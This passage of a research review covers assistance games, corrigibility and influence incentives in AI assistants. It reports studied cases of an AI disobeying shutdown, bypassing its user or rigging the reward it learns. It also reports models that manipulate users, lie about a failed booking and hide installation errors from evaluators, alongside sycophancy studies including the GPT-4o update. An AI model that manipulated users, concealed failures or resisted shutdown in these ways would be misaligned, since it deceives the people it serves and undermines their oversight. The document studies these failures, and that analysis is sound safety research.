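so the assistant still expects her to gain from the booking. If she says no again, and her mistakes are independent, the chance falls to 19% and the assistant gives up. An assistant that is somewhat too confident can therefore still learn from a person who insists.

The assistant can't learn this way if its candidates leave out her reason for saying no, such as her dog. If every candidate gives the flight a value of +10, the assistant is certain the flight is good. Asking is then worth 10 × (1 − ε), which is less than 10 for any ε above zero, so the assistant doesn't ask. If she objects anyway, it concludes that she made a mistake, and if she keeps objecting, it learns only that she makes more mistakes than it thought. This is an extreme version of the inference ceiling in the block game.

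An assistant with a good model of the person can do better than one that simply obeys. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) argues, according to Neth, that an AI shouldn't always defer to people who act irrationally. Suppose Alice always wants a window seat but clicks on the wrong seat one time in five. An assistant that obeys each click gets her the right seat 80% of the time, while one that goes by the majority of her last nine clicks gets it right 98% of the time.

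Now suppose that Alice makes no mistakes. She wants a window seat on short flights and an aisle seat on long ones, and one flight in five is long. She again clicks the window seat 80% of the time and the aisle seat 20%. If the assistant doesn't take the length of the flight into account, her record looks the same as that of someone who always wants the window but sometimes clicks the wrong seat. The obedient assistant now gets the right seat every time, while the other usually overrides her on long flights and gets the right seat about 80% of the time.

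So a missing feature can make obeying Alice safer than inferring what she wants, without leaving any trace in the assistant's data. Obedience is safer here because Alice can take the length of the flight into account and the assistant can't. Before treating her unusual choices as mistakes, an assistant could look for features that predict them. It would quickly find the length of the flight if it had recorded it, but the dog might never appear in its data.

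### Repeated questions and costly questions

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, study how deference changes when the game lasts more than one round, when the person makes mistakes and when giving feedback is a burden to her. They call a robot corrigible if it gives her the chance to switch it off and shuts down when she tells it to.

In a game with only one round, a robot has nothing better to do than obey a person who tells it to switch off. If the game has 100 rounds and she rejects the robot's first plan and tells it to switch off, it still has 99 rounds in which it might propose something she likes. It learns that the first plan was bad, but its best move is to disobey her by doing nothing for the rest of the round and then proposing another plan.

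Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the person a third answer, "wait", which rejects the plan but leaves the robot on. She can say "wait" if a better plan might exist, so the robot can infer from a shutdown order that no plan is worth trying. The fix depends on her choosing correctly between "wait" and shutdown, and a long conditional plan is harder to judge than a single action. She will probably make more mistakes as plans get longer, which gives the robot more reason to disregard her.

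If the robot asked only about small, simple steps, it would have to ask very often. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks for permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion, and is so annoying that it is practically useless. Suppose each question subtracts 1 point from the robot's score. A robot that is 60% sure of an action should still ask a person who never errs, because her answer is worth 4 points. If the robot is 95% sure, her answer is worth only half a point, so it should act without asking.

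A commenter on their essay doubts that small steps are always safe to approve. A person asked to approve individual bits that an AI sends over the internet would not know what the bits would do together. The commenter also thinks that a person's mistakes matter less than errors in the AI's model of those mistakes. If the AI knew exactly how the person makes mistakes, it could still learn what she wants from her mistaken answers.

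Freedman and Gleave are somewhat reassured by how their robots fail. Most of them pause, gather more information or act fairly cautiously, and they are unlikely to carry out the plan the person has just rejected. A robot that won't shut down but drops the rejected plan is much less dangerous than one that disables its switch to carry out its plan. Freedman and Gleave don't settle how far this milder behaviour would persist under further changes to the assumptions.

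### When the person and the assistant see different things

An assistant may also have good reason not to ask when it knows something that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with an assistant that has written some code to delete files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the code is either legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. She sees only the version and the assistant sees only the type of code. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

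| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should say yes on version 2.0, where the average is +2, and no on version 1.0, where it is −1. This yields an average of 1 point over all four cases. The best policy is to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, which yields an average of 1.75. Legacy code does little harm on the wrong version, and running it without asking avoids a refusal on version 1.0, where it works.

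Both are perfectly rational and want the same thing. The assistant bypasses her because she can't see the code, so her yes or no would make poor use of what they each know. If it could first tell her which type of code it had written, she could make the right decision every time, for an average of 2 points. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can communicate everything it observes, always deferring to a rational person is among the best policies.

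Partial improvements can have the opposite effect. In another version of the game, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, each equally likely, and the code is of type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version, the assistant does best by always asking. She says yes only on version 2.0, and the average is 1 point. If she sees the whole number, she also says yes on version 1.1, because type B code gains more there than type A code loses. Asking about type A code then no longer prevents the loss of 2 points on version 1.1, and it still misses the gain of 1 point on version 1.0. The assistant therefore does best by running type A code without asking, and the average rises to 1.33 points. The extra information makes her better off, even though the assistant defers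 to her less.

Garber and colleagues find the same pattern in other games when the assistant knows less, or when it can send the person a few more messages but still can't tell her everything. So a designer can't assume that more information or communication will make an assistant defer more. The researchers don't know how often their examples would arise in practice.

Garber and colleagues argue that the best policies in these games can bypass the person in ways that matter to her, even though they give her the highest payoff by definition, because the payoff may leave out some of what she cares about. For example, she might want to approve any deletion on her own computer, even if the files would be the same in the end. If the designer overlooks this, the assistant may delete the right files without the approval she wanted.

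### Deference without uncertainty about preferences

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds a second policy to a trained AI system and leaves the original policy unchanged. At each step, the second policy decides whether to act ("play") or defer ("ask"), and the person simultaneously decides whether to "trust" the system or "oversee" it. If the system asks and the person oversees, she can replace its action or shut it down. Otherwise, the original system's action goes ahead, even if she chose to oversee it. This approach doesn't rely on the assistant being unsure what the person wants.

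In the main version of the game, both players receive the same reward:

reward = −λ (if the action is unsafe) − c_ask (if the AI asks) − c_over (if the person oversees)

For example, suppose λ is 50, the other two costs are 0.1 each, and oversight always replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. Over a single step, asking and overseeing together cost 0.2, so they are worthwhile whenever the action has more than a 0.4% chance of being unsafe. In this game, learning more about the person's tastes doesn't weaken the reason to ask, because the reward depends on safety and effort.

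Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if the AI gains by acting instead of asking, the person can't lose by it. The game must be a Markov potential game, in which a change in either player's policy changes that player's value by the same amount as it changes a shared quantity. A policy change that raises the AI's value therefore also raises the shared quantity, which counts towards the person's value too. They also assume that the person doesn't benefit from being asked for its own sake. When both players have the same reward, the result is true by definition, so the hard part is giving the AI that reward.

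The researchers tested the game in a grid world where an AI had learned an efficient route before they added lava across it. The simulated overseer could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, and replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. After training, the pair avoided the lava completely and still reached the goal. The AI asked and the overseer stepped in on about 28% of steps.

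In a second test, two language models with about 30 billion parameters each learned to play the two roles in simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On tasks they hadn't trained on, the AI asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the overseer stepped in at 99.8% and 2.7%. The two models learned to coordinate, but a person might miss more warnings, tire of the questions or start approving everything. The researchers also defined each task's risky steps and penalties in advance, and they leave tests with human overseers to future work.

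Overman and Bayati expect people to define "unsafe", which is easier than describing everything they want, but people can still leave things out. A travel assistant trained this way might ask before every large payment, however sure it was of Alice's taste, because its designer had listed unapproved payments as unsafe. It would still book her on an airline that doesn't take her dog, without asking, if the ticket was cheap and nobody had included the dog in the list.

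## How the objective can reward changing the person

An assistant that asks Alice before it books a flight can still influence her answer through how it words the question. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that any AI whose goal involves steps that run through its users has, by default, an incentive to optimise the users too. For example, an AI that follows instructions will predict more success if it receives easier ones.

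Suppose the assistant's objective is the probability that it carries out whatever Alice asks. She is about to ask for a flight to Lisbon that takes her dog. The assistant expects to find one 60% of the time, but it can find an ordinary flight 99% of the time. If it first tells her about a dog that fell ill in the cabin, there is an 80% chance that she will leave hers at home and ask for an ordinary flight. Telling the story raises its chance of success from 60% to 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 91%. The objective doesn't account for whether such illnesses are common or whether she will miss the dog.

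The assistant maximises a quantity that depends on Alice's request, so it optimises Alice as well as the booking, which is called user maximisation. This gives the objective an influence incentive, meaning that every best policy changes the person's preferences or judgements from what they would otherwise have been. The designer could instead hold the request fixed at what Alice would have asked for if the assistant had said nothing. The assistant would then gain nothing from telling Alice the story, because its chance of finding a flight that takes the dog would still be 60%.

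An assistance game fixes θ, the person's preferences, before the assistant acts. This seems to offer the same protection, but the assistant still has to infer θ.

### When preferences count as a fixed fact

Stuart Armstrong devised a model in which an AI treats a person's preferences as fixed and harms her anyway. The AI either forces heroin on her or leaves her alone. She then does one of five things, ranging from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. Her actions have almost no value in themselves, but they reveal what she wants.

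Five of the AI's candidate utility functions are simple. For example, if she dislikes heroin, forcing it on her scores −1 and leaving her alone scores 1. If she strongly dislikes it, the scores are −2 and 2. The other 20 are compound, meaning that what she wants depends on what the AI has done. In one of them, she strongly likes heroin if the AI forces it on her and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise. Forcing it on her then scores 2 and leaving her alone scores 1, because she gets what she wants either way but wants it more strongly when forced.

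Armstrong gives the AI a sensible prior, with a probability of 0.45 on "dislikes" and 0.45 on "strongly dislikes". Those two candidates contribute 0.45 × (−1) + 0.45 × (−2) = −1.35 to the value of forcing. The remaining 10% can add at most 0.2, so forcing has a negative value and the AI leaves her alone.

The AI then learns how people behave. Someone who has had heroin forced on her desperately seeks more, and someone who has not had it forced on her moderately avoids it. If people are rational, as the AI assumes, only the compound candidate described above fits both facts.

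| What the AI believes | Value of forcing heroin | Value of leaving her alone |
|---|---|---|
| Its prior | At most −1.15 | At least 1.15 |
| It knows how people react and assumes that they are rational | 2 | 1 |
| It knows how people react and that forced heroin makes anyone seek more | At most −0.45 | 1 |

The AI in the second row forces heroin on her. According to its model, this doesn't change her preferences, because she always had this conditional taste and the AI has only discovered it. It predicts her behavior perfectly.

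The AI in the third row knows the same facts but has a better behaviour model. If forced heroin makes everyone seek more, whatever they wanted before, her craving is not evidence about her preferences. The AI then has only her mild avoidance to go on, and it assigns a probability of at least 82% that she simply dislikes heroin.

As with the woman and her alarm clock, more observation can't show which explanation is right, so it won't move the AI from the second row to the third. In Armstrong's model, the AI behaves worse after it gets better at predicting people.

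### The same pattern in harmless cases

The same formal structure applies to cases other than heroin. If the AI gives a single sock to someone who had no interest in socks, and she then goes looking for another, her preferences have changed, but hardly anyone would call this manipulation. A conditional preference can also be rational. If a drug only relieved its own withdrawal symptoms, a sensible person would refuse the first dose but would seek a second after having the first.

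The objection is correct, so a designer can't simply forbid the AI from acting on preferences that its own actions bring about. That rule would also forbid the second sock. As in the example of the climbing video, the designer can't tell from behaviour which changes count as the person's own, and has to decide that beforehand.

The withdrawal drug also shows a problem with the AI's comparison of 2 with 1. Once someone has had a dose, her craving shows that she prefers more of the drug to none, but not that she prefers having had the dose to never having had it, because she never gets to make that choice. Subtracting 3 points from everything that follows a forced dose wouldn't change any of her choices, but it would turn the 2 into −1, so the AI would leave her alone.

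### Steering what it learns

If an AI learns about a person's preferences while acting on them, it may be able to steer the learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* studies this using the example of a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child can get 10 points under the banker's reward function but only 1 under the doctor's, because banking is easier to succeed in. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Whether this counts as learning depends on what the parents would say.

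| What the parents would say | What the choice of parent does | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Nothing, since either parent reveals the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | It can change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | It determines the career | Riggable |

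Learning is uninfluenceable if it works entirely by finding out which of several possible worlds is the real one:

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | world) · P(world | history)

R is a reward function, and the history is everything the AI has done and seen. The AI's actions can help it discover which world it is in but can't change which reward function is right in that world. Unriggable learning meets the weaker condition that the average of the reward functions the AI might end up with is the same whatever it does.

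The weaker condition, unriggability, still permits some odd behaviour. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions for white and black, so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Each reward function has a 50% chance of being used with or without the swap, so the learning is unriggable. The AI makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

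Riggable learning can even lead the child to choose an option that is worse under both reward functions. Suppose the child loses a point under both by asking the mother instead of the father. The child still asks her, because her answer sets the goal that is easier to achieve. That earns 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 point after asking the father.

In a small grid world, the same kind of AI chooses not to learn at all. Both parents are certain to say "doctor", each step takes away 0.1 points, and an AI that has asked neither parent gives each career half the weight. If it goes straight for the banker's money, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 points. If it asks a parent first, it can get at most 0.7 points. So it avoids asking, although it could predict the answer, and its reward by the doctor's standard is −0.1. Uncertainty gave the robot in the off-switch game a reason to ask, but it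 gives this AI a reason not to, because the answer changes the target that the AI is scored on.

Which way an AI steers also depends on the units of each reward. If the designer multiplied the doctor's reward by 20, the child would expect 20 points from asking the father and 9 from asking the mother, and would become a doctor. *Pitfalls* proves that for any riggable learning process, the designer can relabel the reward functions by rescaling, shifting or mixing them so that the AI is certain to sacrifice reward, as the child did.

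Armstrong considered using this sensitivity to detect manipulation. If a small change of units flips the preferences that an AI steers someone towards, the AI is probably manipulating her. He then noticed that this test would miss an important case, in which the AI turns her into a yes-man who agrees to whatever it suggests. That would help the AI under almost any choice of units.

### What it costs to rule out influence

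A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened without the AI's interference. *Pitfalls* illustrates this with a reward function in an envelope. If the AI maximises whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own and put it there. It gains nothing by doing this if it instead maximises the function the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the AI on, because what it writes is not evidence of what that function would have been.

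If the learning process is uninfluenceable, people can't change the target later. *Pitfalls* concludes that if people can modify the learning process while the AI is running, the process is almost certainly riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to get a great deal right in advance, including precise definitions of "asking" and "parent". This conflicts with the advice from earlier sections to let the person keep revising the objective. If the AI's target is what Alice would have said last Tuesday, the AI can't change that target by manipulating her today, but it also has no reason to treat her objection today as a correction.

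Being uninfluenceable isn't enough to make an AI safe, either. The AI in the heroin model is uninfluenceable because it treats the person's utility function as a fact about the world, and its actions don't affect which one it infers. An uninfluenceable AI can't steer the learning process its designer specified, but if that process wrongly classifies addiction as a preference, the AI will learn that error.

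### Training on users' approval

The AIs in these models plan their influence, but training can also reward unplanned influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns when its score is the user's approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. Each round of training made the best-rated kinds of answer more likely and the worst-rated less likely.

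In one set of conversations, a user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to discourage the user from taking the trip, for instance by asking whether she was sure about going to New York in that weather.

Other simulated users were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and approved when the model encouraged them. The researchers didn't think most people would respond like this, so they reduced the share of such users to as little as 2% and had the rest reward sensible advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, so developers who looked at its average behaviour would have missed the problem.

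The researchers then tried to prevent this:

- They had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model replaced lying with talking people out of the trip, which is harder to detect. In the conversations about temptation, the filter caught most of the harmful answers, and the model still learned to give them from the borderline ones that remained.
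- They mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total. The model's conduct hardly improved, but it looked less harmful on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same behaviour. But the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that determined what those users approved of. They call one of their scenarios unrealistic, but argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real people give similar ratings. The conversations also lasted only a turn or two. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can teach a model to influence ratings and decisions within a conversation. It can't show a lasting change in anyone's preferences, because the simulated users didn't exist outside the conversation.

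### Evaluators who see part of the outcome

Training can reward a model for misleading people even if they aren't gullible. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when the evaluator is reasonable but can't see everything. In the paper's example, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. The assistant can attempt an installation openly, attempt it with error messages switched off, or skip it.

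Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points, a failure shown in the log −5, a hidden failure −7, and skipping the installation 0. Attempts succeed half the time. When the log contains no message about the installation, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant skipped the step, so she values that log at −0.7.

| What the assistant does | Real average value | Average value to the evaluator |
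|---|---|---|
| Attempts openly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attempts with errors hidden | −0.5 | 2.65 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.7 |

Training on the person's judgements favours hiding errors, the option with the lowest real value. It stops favouring this only if she comes to believe that more than about 71% of logs that show no errors hide a failure.

Training can also go wrong when the evaluator is too suspicious. If she assumes that the assistant skipped any step missing from the log, training can favour long, detailed logs that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call hiding errors deceptive inflation. They prove that if what the evaluator sees is a fixed function of what happened, any policy that looks best to her but isn't must show at least one of the two.

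They also built a version of the training that was given exactly what the evaluator would believe after seeing each log. In three of four test cases, it found the best action where ordinary training had failed, although they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, several reward functions still fitted the feedback, and the assistant kept hiding errors. This version requires more precise knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs than anyone has outside a simulation.

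The evaluator in this model wants the same things throughout, and the assistant changes only what she believes.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that hundreds of millions of people had access to, giving users' ratings a larger role in its training. It released the update on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

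The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company's initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests before the release had the same problem as the training, because a trial that measures approval can't detect when a model has become too good at winning it. In small trials, people who used the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the model because of the users' response.

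This happened in a product people were using, so in one respect it is more informative than a simulation. But it is weaker evidence about causes, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and described its account as an early assessment.

### Where sycophancy comes from

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models (OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3) after each stage of training and found that most of their sycophancy was present before training from human preferences, which researchers often blame for it. When the models had only learned to imitate example answers, they already scored at least 92% as high on three sycophancy tests as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest rise after this imitation stage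 was in how often OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions, from 80% to 94%, and most of it came after preference training, during a stage that rewards answers a program can check.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) also used the OLMo 3 training process in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They found that preference training could make a model sycophantic even when the data was unrelated to sycophancy. Developers often have other models write the answers that the new model learns to compare. How sycophantic the new model became depended strongly on how much those other models differed in sycophancy.

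The two findings are compatible. A model can pick up the habit from ordinary text and example answers, and preference training can then strengthen or weaken it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a theory of when preference training strengthens it. If the people who compare answers have a particular kind of bias towards answers that match a user's premise, the learned reward favours agreement over correctness, and optimising harder for that reward increases the agreement. Yang and colleagues studied published datasets, so their result is weak evidence about a company that keeps training on its own users' ratings.

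Several studies suggest that real ratings contain this bias. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, and that participants in its experiments rated sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that when users of the assistant Claude gave feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them, in ways they might regret, got more thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This might reflect a flaw in short-term ratings, or some people might really want to defer to an AI, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

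### Whether people's preferences change

An AI can have an incentive to change people without succeeding, and the reverse is also possible. Experiments with real users mostly measure how people change, not whether the AI has an incentive to change them.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to talk about it with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other. After a five-minute conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect held whichever partner people had originally wanted.

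That is a large shift for five minutes, but people's values may not have changed. Participants who talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected, so many of them may still have wanted support and changed their minds about where to get it. Talking to a stranger also made people more likely to choose a stranger again. Participants in the study answered immediately afterwards, while the conversation was fresh.

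Shi and colleagues ran a further experiment with OpenAI, which lasted 28 days and had 981 participants. Daily conversations with ChatGPT moved people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. The final survey came after 28 days of conversations, so it doesn't show how long the shift would last without them.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, isolated the effect of sycophancy in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Participants either discussed personal matters with an AI instructed to be sycophantic, neutral or challenging, or had no AI. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group's preference for advice from friends and family over the AI's was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. People in the sycophantic group were also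 slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70). The researchers found no significant difference in how much time people spent with others or in how intellectually humble they were. In a separate test with 500 people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI over the other two, mostly because they felt it understood them.

So people prefer the same style that shifts where they turn for advice, and that combination would make an incentive to influence them matter. But Ibrahim and colleagues produced the sycophancy with instructions, and no training process rewarded the AI for the shift. Williams and colleagues did study training, but without human participants.

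In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people ask a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some used a version that had access to their earlier conversations or to information about them from a survey, and the rest used a version with neither. How close people felt to the AI and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, though personalisation did affect how they sought advice and what they told the model about themselves.

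Reasoning carefully may not fully protect a person either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule as she talks to a chatbot. With an impartial chatbot, she almost never becomes 99% sure of something false. This happens more often the more sycophantic the chatbot is, because her messages reflect what she already believes and its replies push her further in that direction. A chatbot that makes things up without regard to her views also misleads her, but less often. Because the user is simulated and idealised, the results show how such a spiral could happen, but not how often it happens to people.

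## Which preferences count when they change over time

An assistance game represents the person's preferences with a single θ that stays the same. But people change their minds, sometimes because of the assistant. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. The assistant can't follow both her earlier preference and her current one.

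The assistant could also end the conflict by changing what Alice wants. If its goal is her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may work better than encouraging her to eat well. She would then eat badly, feel fine about it, and approve of everything the assistant did, even though it would have horrified her when she made the rule.

### A model in which θ can change

Researchers usually describe an assistant's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how likely each next state is, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic reward Markov decision process, where the rule

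P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of the next state of the world s′ and the person's next preferences θ′ together. The assistant's action a can affect both. Each θ has its own reward function, which can rate any step, including steps that happen while the person has a different θ. Alice can therefore object today to a future in which she happily eats fast food every night. Carroll and colleagues let θ include moods and beliefs as well as preferences, because current methods for learning rewards don't separate them.

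They define three terms:

- Natural change is how θ would develop if the assistant always did nothing.
- A policy influences the person if it makes any sequence of θs more or less likely than it would be under natural change.
- A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every θ that the person could come to have.

In their sense, an influence incentive can also come from side effects, so an objective can have one without rewarding the change itself.

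Their main example is Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At the next step, he has a conspiracy theorist's preferences if it shows him one and his original preferences if it does nothing.

| | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Reward by Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| Reward by his altered preferences | −100 | 100 |

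When a person becomes a conspiracy theorist, it is unclear which of his preferences the assistant should follow. His original preferences imply that it should never show him conspiracy theories, even after the change, while his altered preferences imply that it should always show them.

Suppose the assistant rates each step by the preferences Bob has at that step and adds up the results. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because Bob still has his original preferences when he sees it. Every later one scores +100.

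| Number of steps | Total if it never shows them | Total if it always shows them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

For any horizon above two steps, the assistant does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues argue that accepting this result because Bob gains more than he loses assumes that rewards at different times can be added, and that a point means the same to both versions of Bob. The second assumption raises the same problem of units as averaging over candidates. Multiplying both of original Bob's numbers by 5 leaves his preferences unchanged, but the assistant then prefers to show him conspiracy theories only if its horizon is at least 13 steps. If the numbers are multiplied by 10, it never does. If original Bob could choose his own numbers, he could make the first loss outweigh all the later gains,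 but the altered Bob could then raise his.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences count. They test each one on Bob and on Derek, a reluctant poet adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He doesn't pursue it on his own, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates each step of it at −10.

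The table shows what each objective favours if both men start with their original preferences. The assistant plans at least three steps ahead under every objective except the myopic one.

| Objective | How it judges what the assistant does | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each step by the preferences he has at that step | Shows conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Every step by the preferences he ends up with | Shows conspiracy theories | Encourages him until the last step |
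| Initial | Every step by the preferences he starts with | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Natural shifts | Each step by the preferences he would have had by then under natural change | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but only policies that preserve natural change are allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Only the current step, by his current preferences | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
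| Privileged | Every step by one set of preferences that the designer picks | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | At least as good as doing nothing by every θ he could have, with no further gain possible for one θ except at another's expense | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The real-time objective is appealing because the person living through a moment judges it. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time roughly follow it, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. But as Bob's case shows, the assistant can gain by giving him preferences that are easier to satisfy.

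One argument for judging by final preferences is that people often judge better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to standard RLHF, whose ratings also come afterwards, and connect it to the sycophancy and deception that such training can produce. The objective ignores Bob's original view completely, so it rewards showing him conspiracy theories even with a horizon of one step, because he rates that step afterwards, as a conspiracy theorist, at +100. In Derek's case, the assistant encourages him to write poetry until the last step and then stops. He gives up poetry and regains his old ambition, and by that ambition the whole period was a success.

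A designer might count only a person's initial preferences, hoping that the assistant then has no reason to change them. Something like this happens when developers learn a reward model once and then train a system to maximise it. One danger is preference lock-in, where the assistant keeps a person's preferences from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the assistant keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it draws him back in. Learning his preferences again later may not help, because the assistant will have kept them the same. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. It would encourage those ways of thinking even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

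Derek's case shows that an assistant serving a person's initial preferences can also change the person. Derek initially puts a high value on being a poet, so the assistant makes him one, but becoming a poet changes his preferences and he now hates it. The assistant keeps encouraging him anyway, because his current unhappiness doesn't count in its objective. Carroll and colleagues note that the unhappiness in such cases can be arbitrarily large.

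The natural-shifts objective avoids some lock-in by allowing for how people's preferences would change on their own. If Bob would have lost interest in conspiracy theories without the assistant, the objective evaluates later steps by the preferences he would have had by then. It doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing. Under this objective, the assistant also gives up on helping people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone.

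The constrained objective rules out all influence, so a system that follows it can't manipulate anyone, but it also can't give a music lesson that makes someone love the piano. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only option it allows the assistant.

A myopic assistant ignores the future, so it can't plan to change Bob for later rewards. It can still change people by accident when the action that influences them also earns an immediate reward, as it does with Derek. It is also worse at any task that requires planning.

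With the privileged objective, the designer decides which preferences are right, such as those of the Alice who wants to be healthy. This works if the designer chooses well, but choosing the right preferences is the problem the objective was supposed to solve. The objective can also lead to unwanted change, as when the designer picks Derek's ambition and the assistant makes him an unhappy poet.

Carroll and colleagues themselves propose ParetoUD. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that every version of the person is at least as well off, by its own standards, as if the assistant had done nothing. The assistant may still influence the person, as long as every version accepts the result. Since doing nothing always meets this condition, they add Pareto efficiency, which requires the assistant to make any improvement that all the versions would accept. With Bob and Derek, no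 such improvement exists.

### Planning further ahead, or less far

An assistant pursuing the real-time objective changes Bob's preferences only if it plans at least three steps ahead, so a designer might limit how far ahead it plans. This rules out forms of influence that take many steps and leaves less time for influence to increase the assistant's reward.

Carroll and colleagues prove that the real-time objective always creates an influence incentive if the horizon is long enough and four conditions hold. The person must have only two possible θs, the change must be irreversible, chance must play no part, and the changed person's long-run average reward per step must be able to exceed the best average without the change. A long horizon matters because the initial loss happens once, while the gain recurs at every step. For example, if changing her loses 1,000 points at first and then gains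 1 point per step, the gains make up for the loss after 1,000 steps.

But a short horizon can also create an influence incentive, because the system doesn't account for long-term harm. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as an example. Suppose someone who trusts a recommender gets 5 points from a news story and 8 from clickbait. Clickbait leaves her disillusioned, and she then gets nothing from more clickbait and 1 point from a news story, which restores her trust. A recommender that looks one step ahead alternates between clickbait and news, for an average of 4.5 points. One that always looks two steps ahead shows only news, for an average of 5. If it is known in advance when she will stop using the service, however, the best strategy is to show clickbait as the last item.

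Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They add that a longer horizon could let a recommender discover how to make people addicted, which a system with a short horizon couldn't plan to do. There may be no single horizon that avoids both problems.

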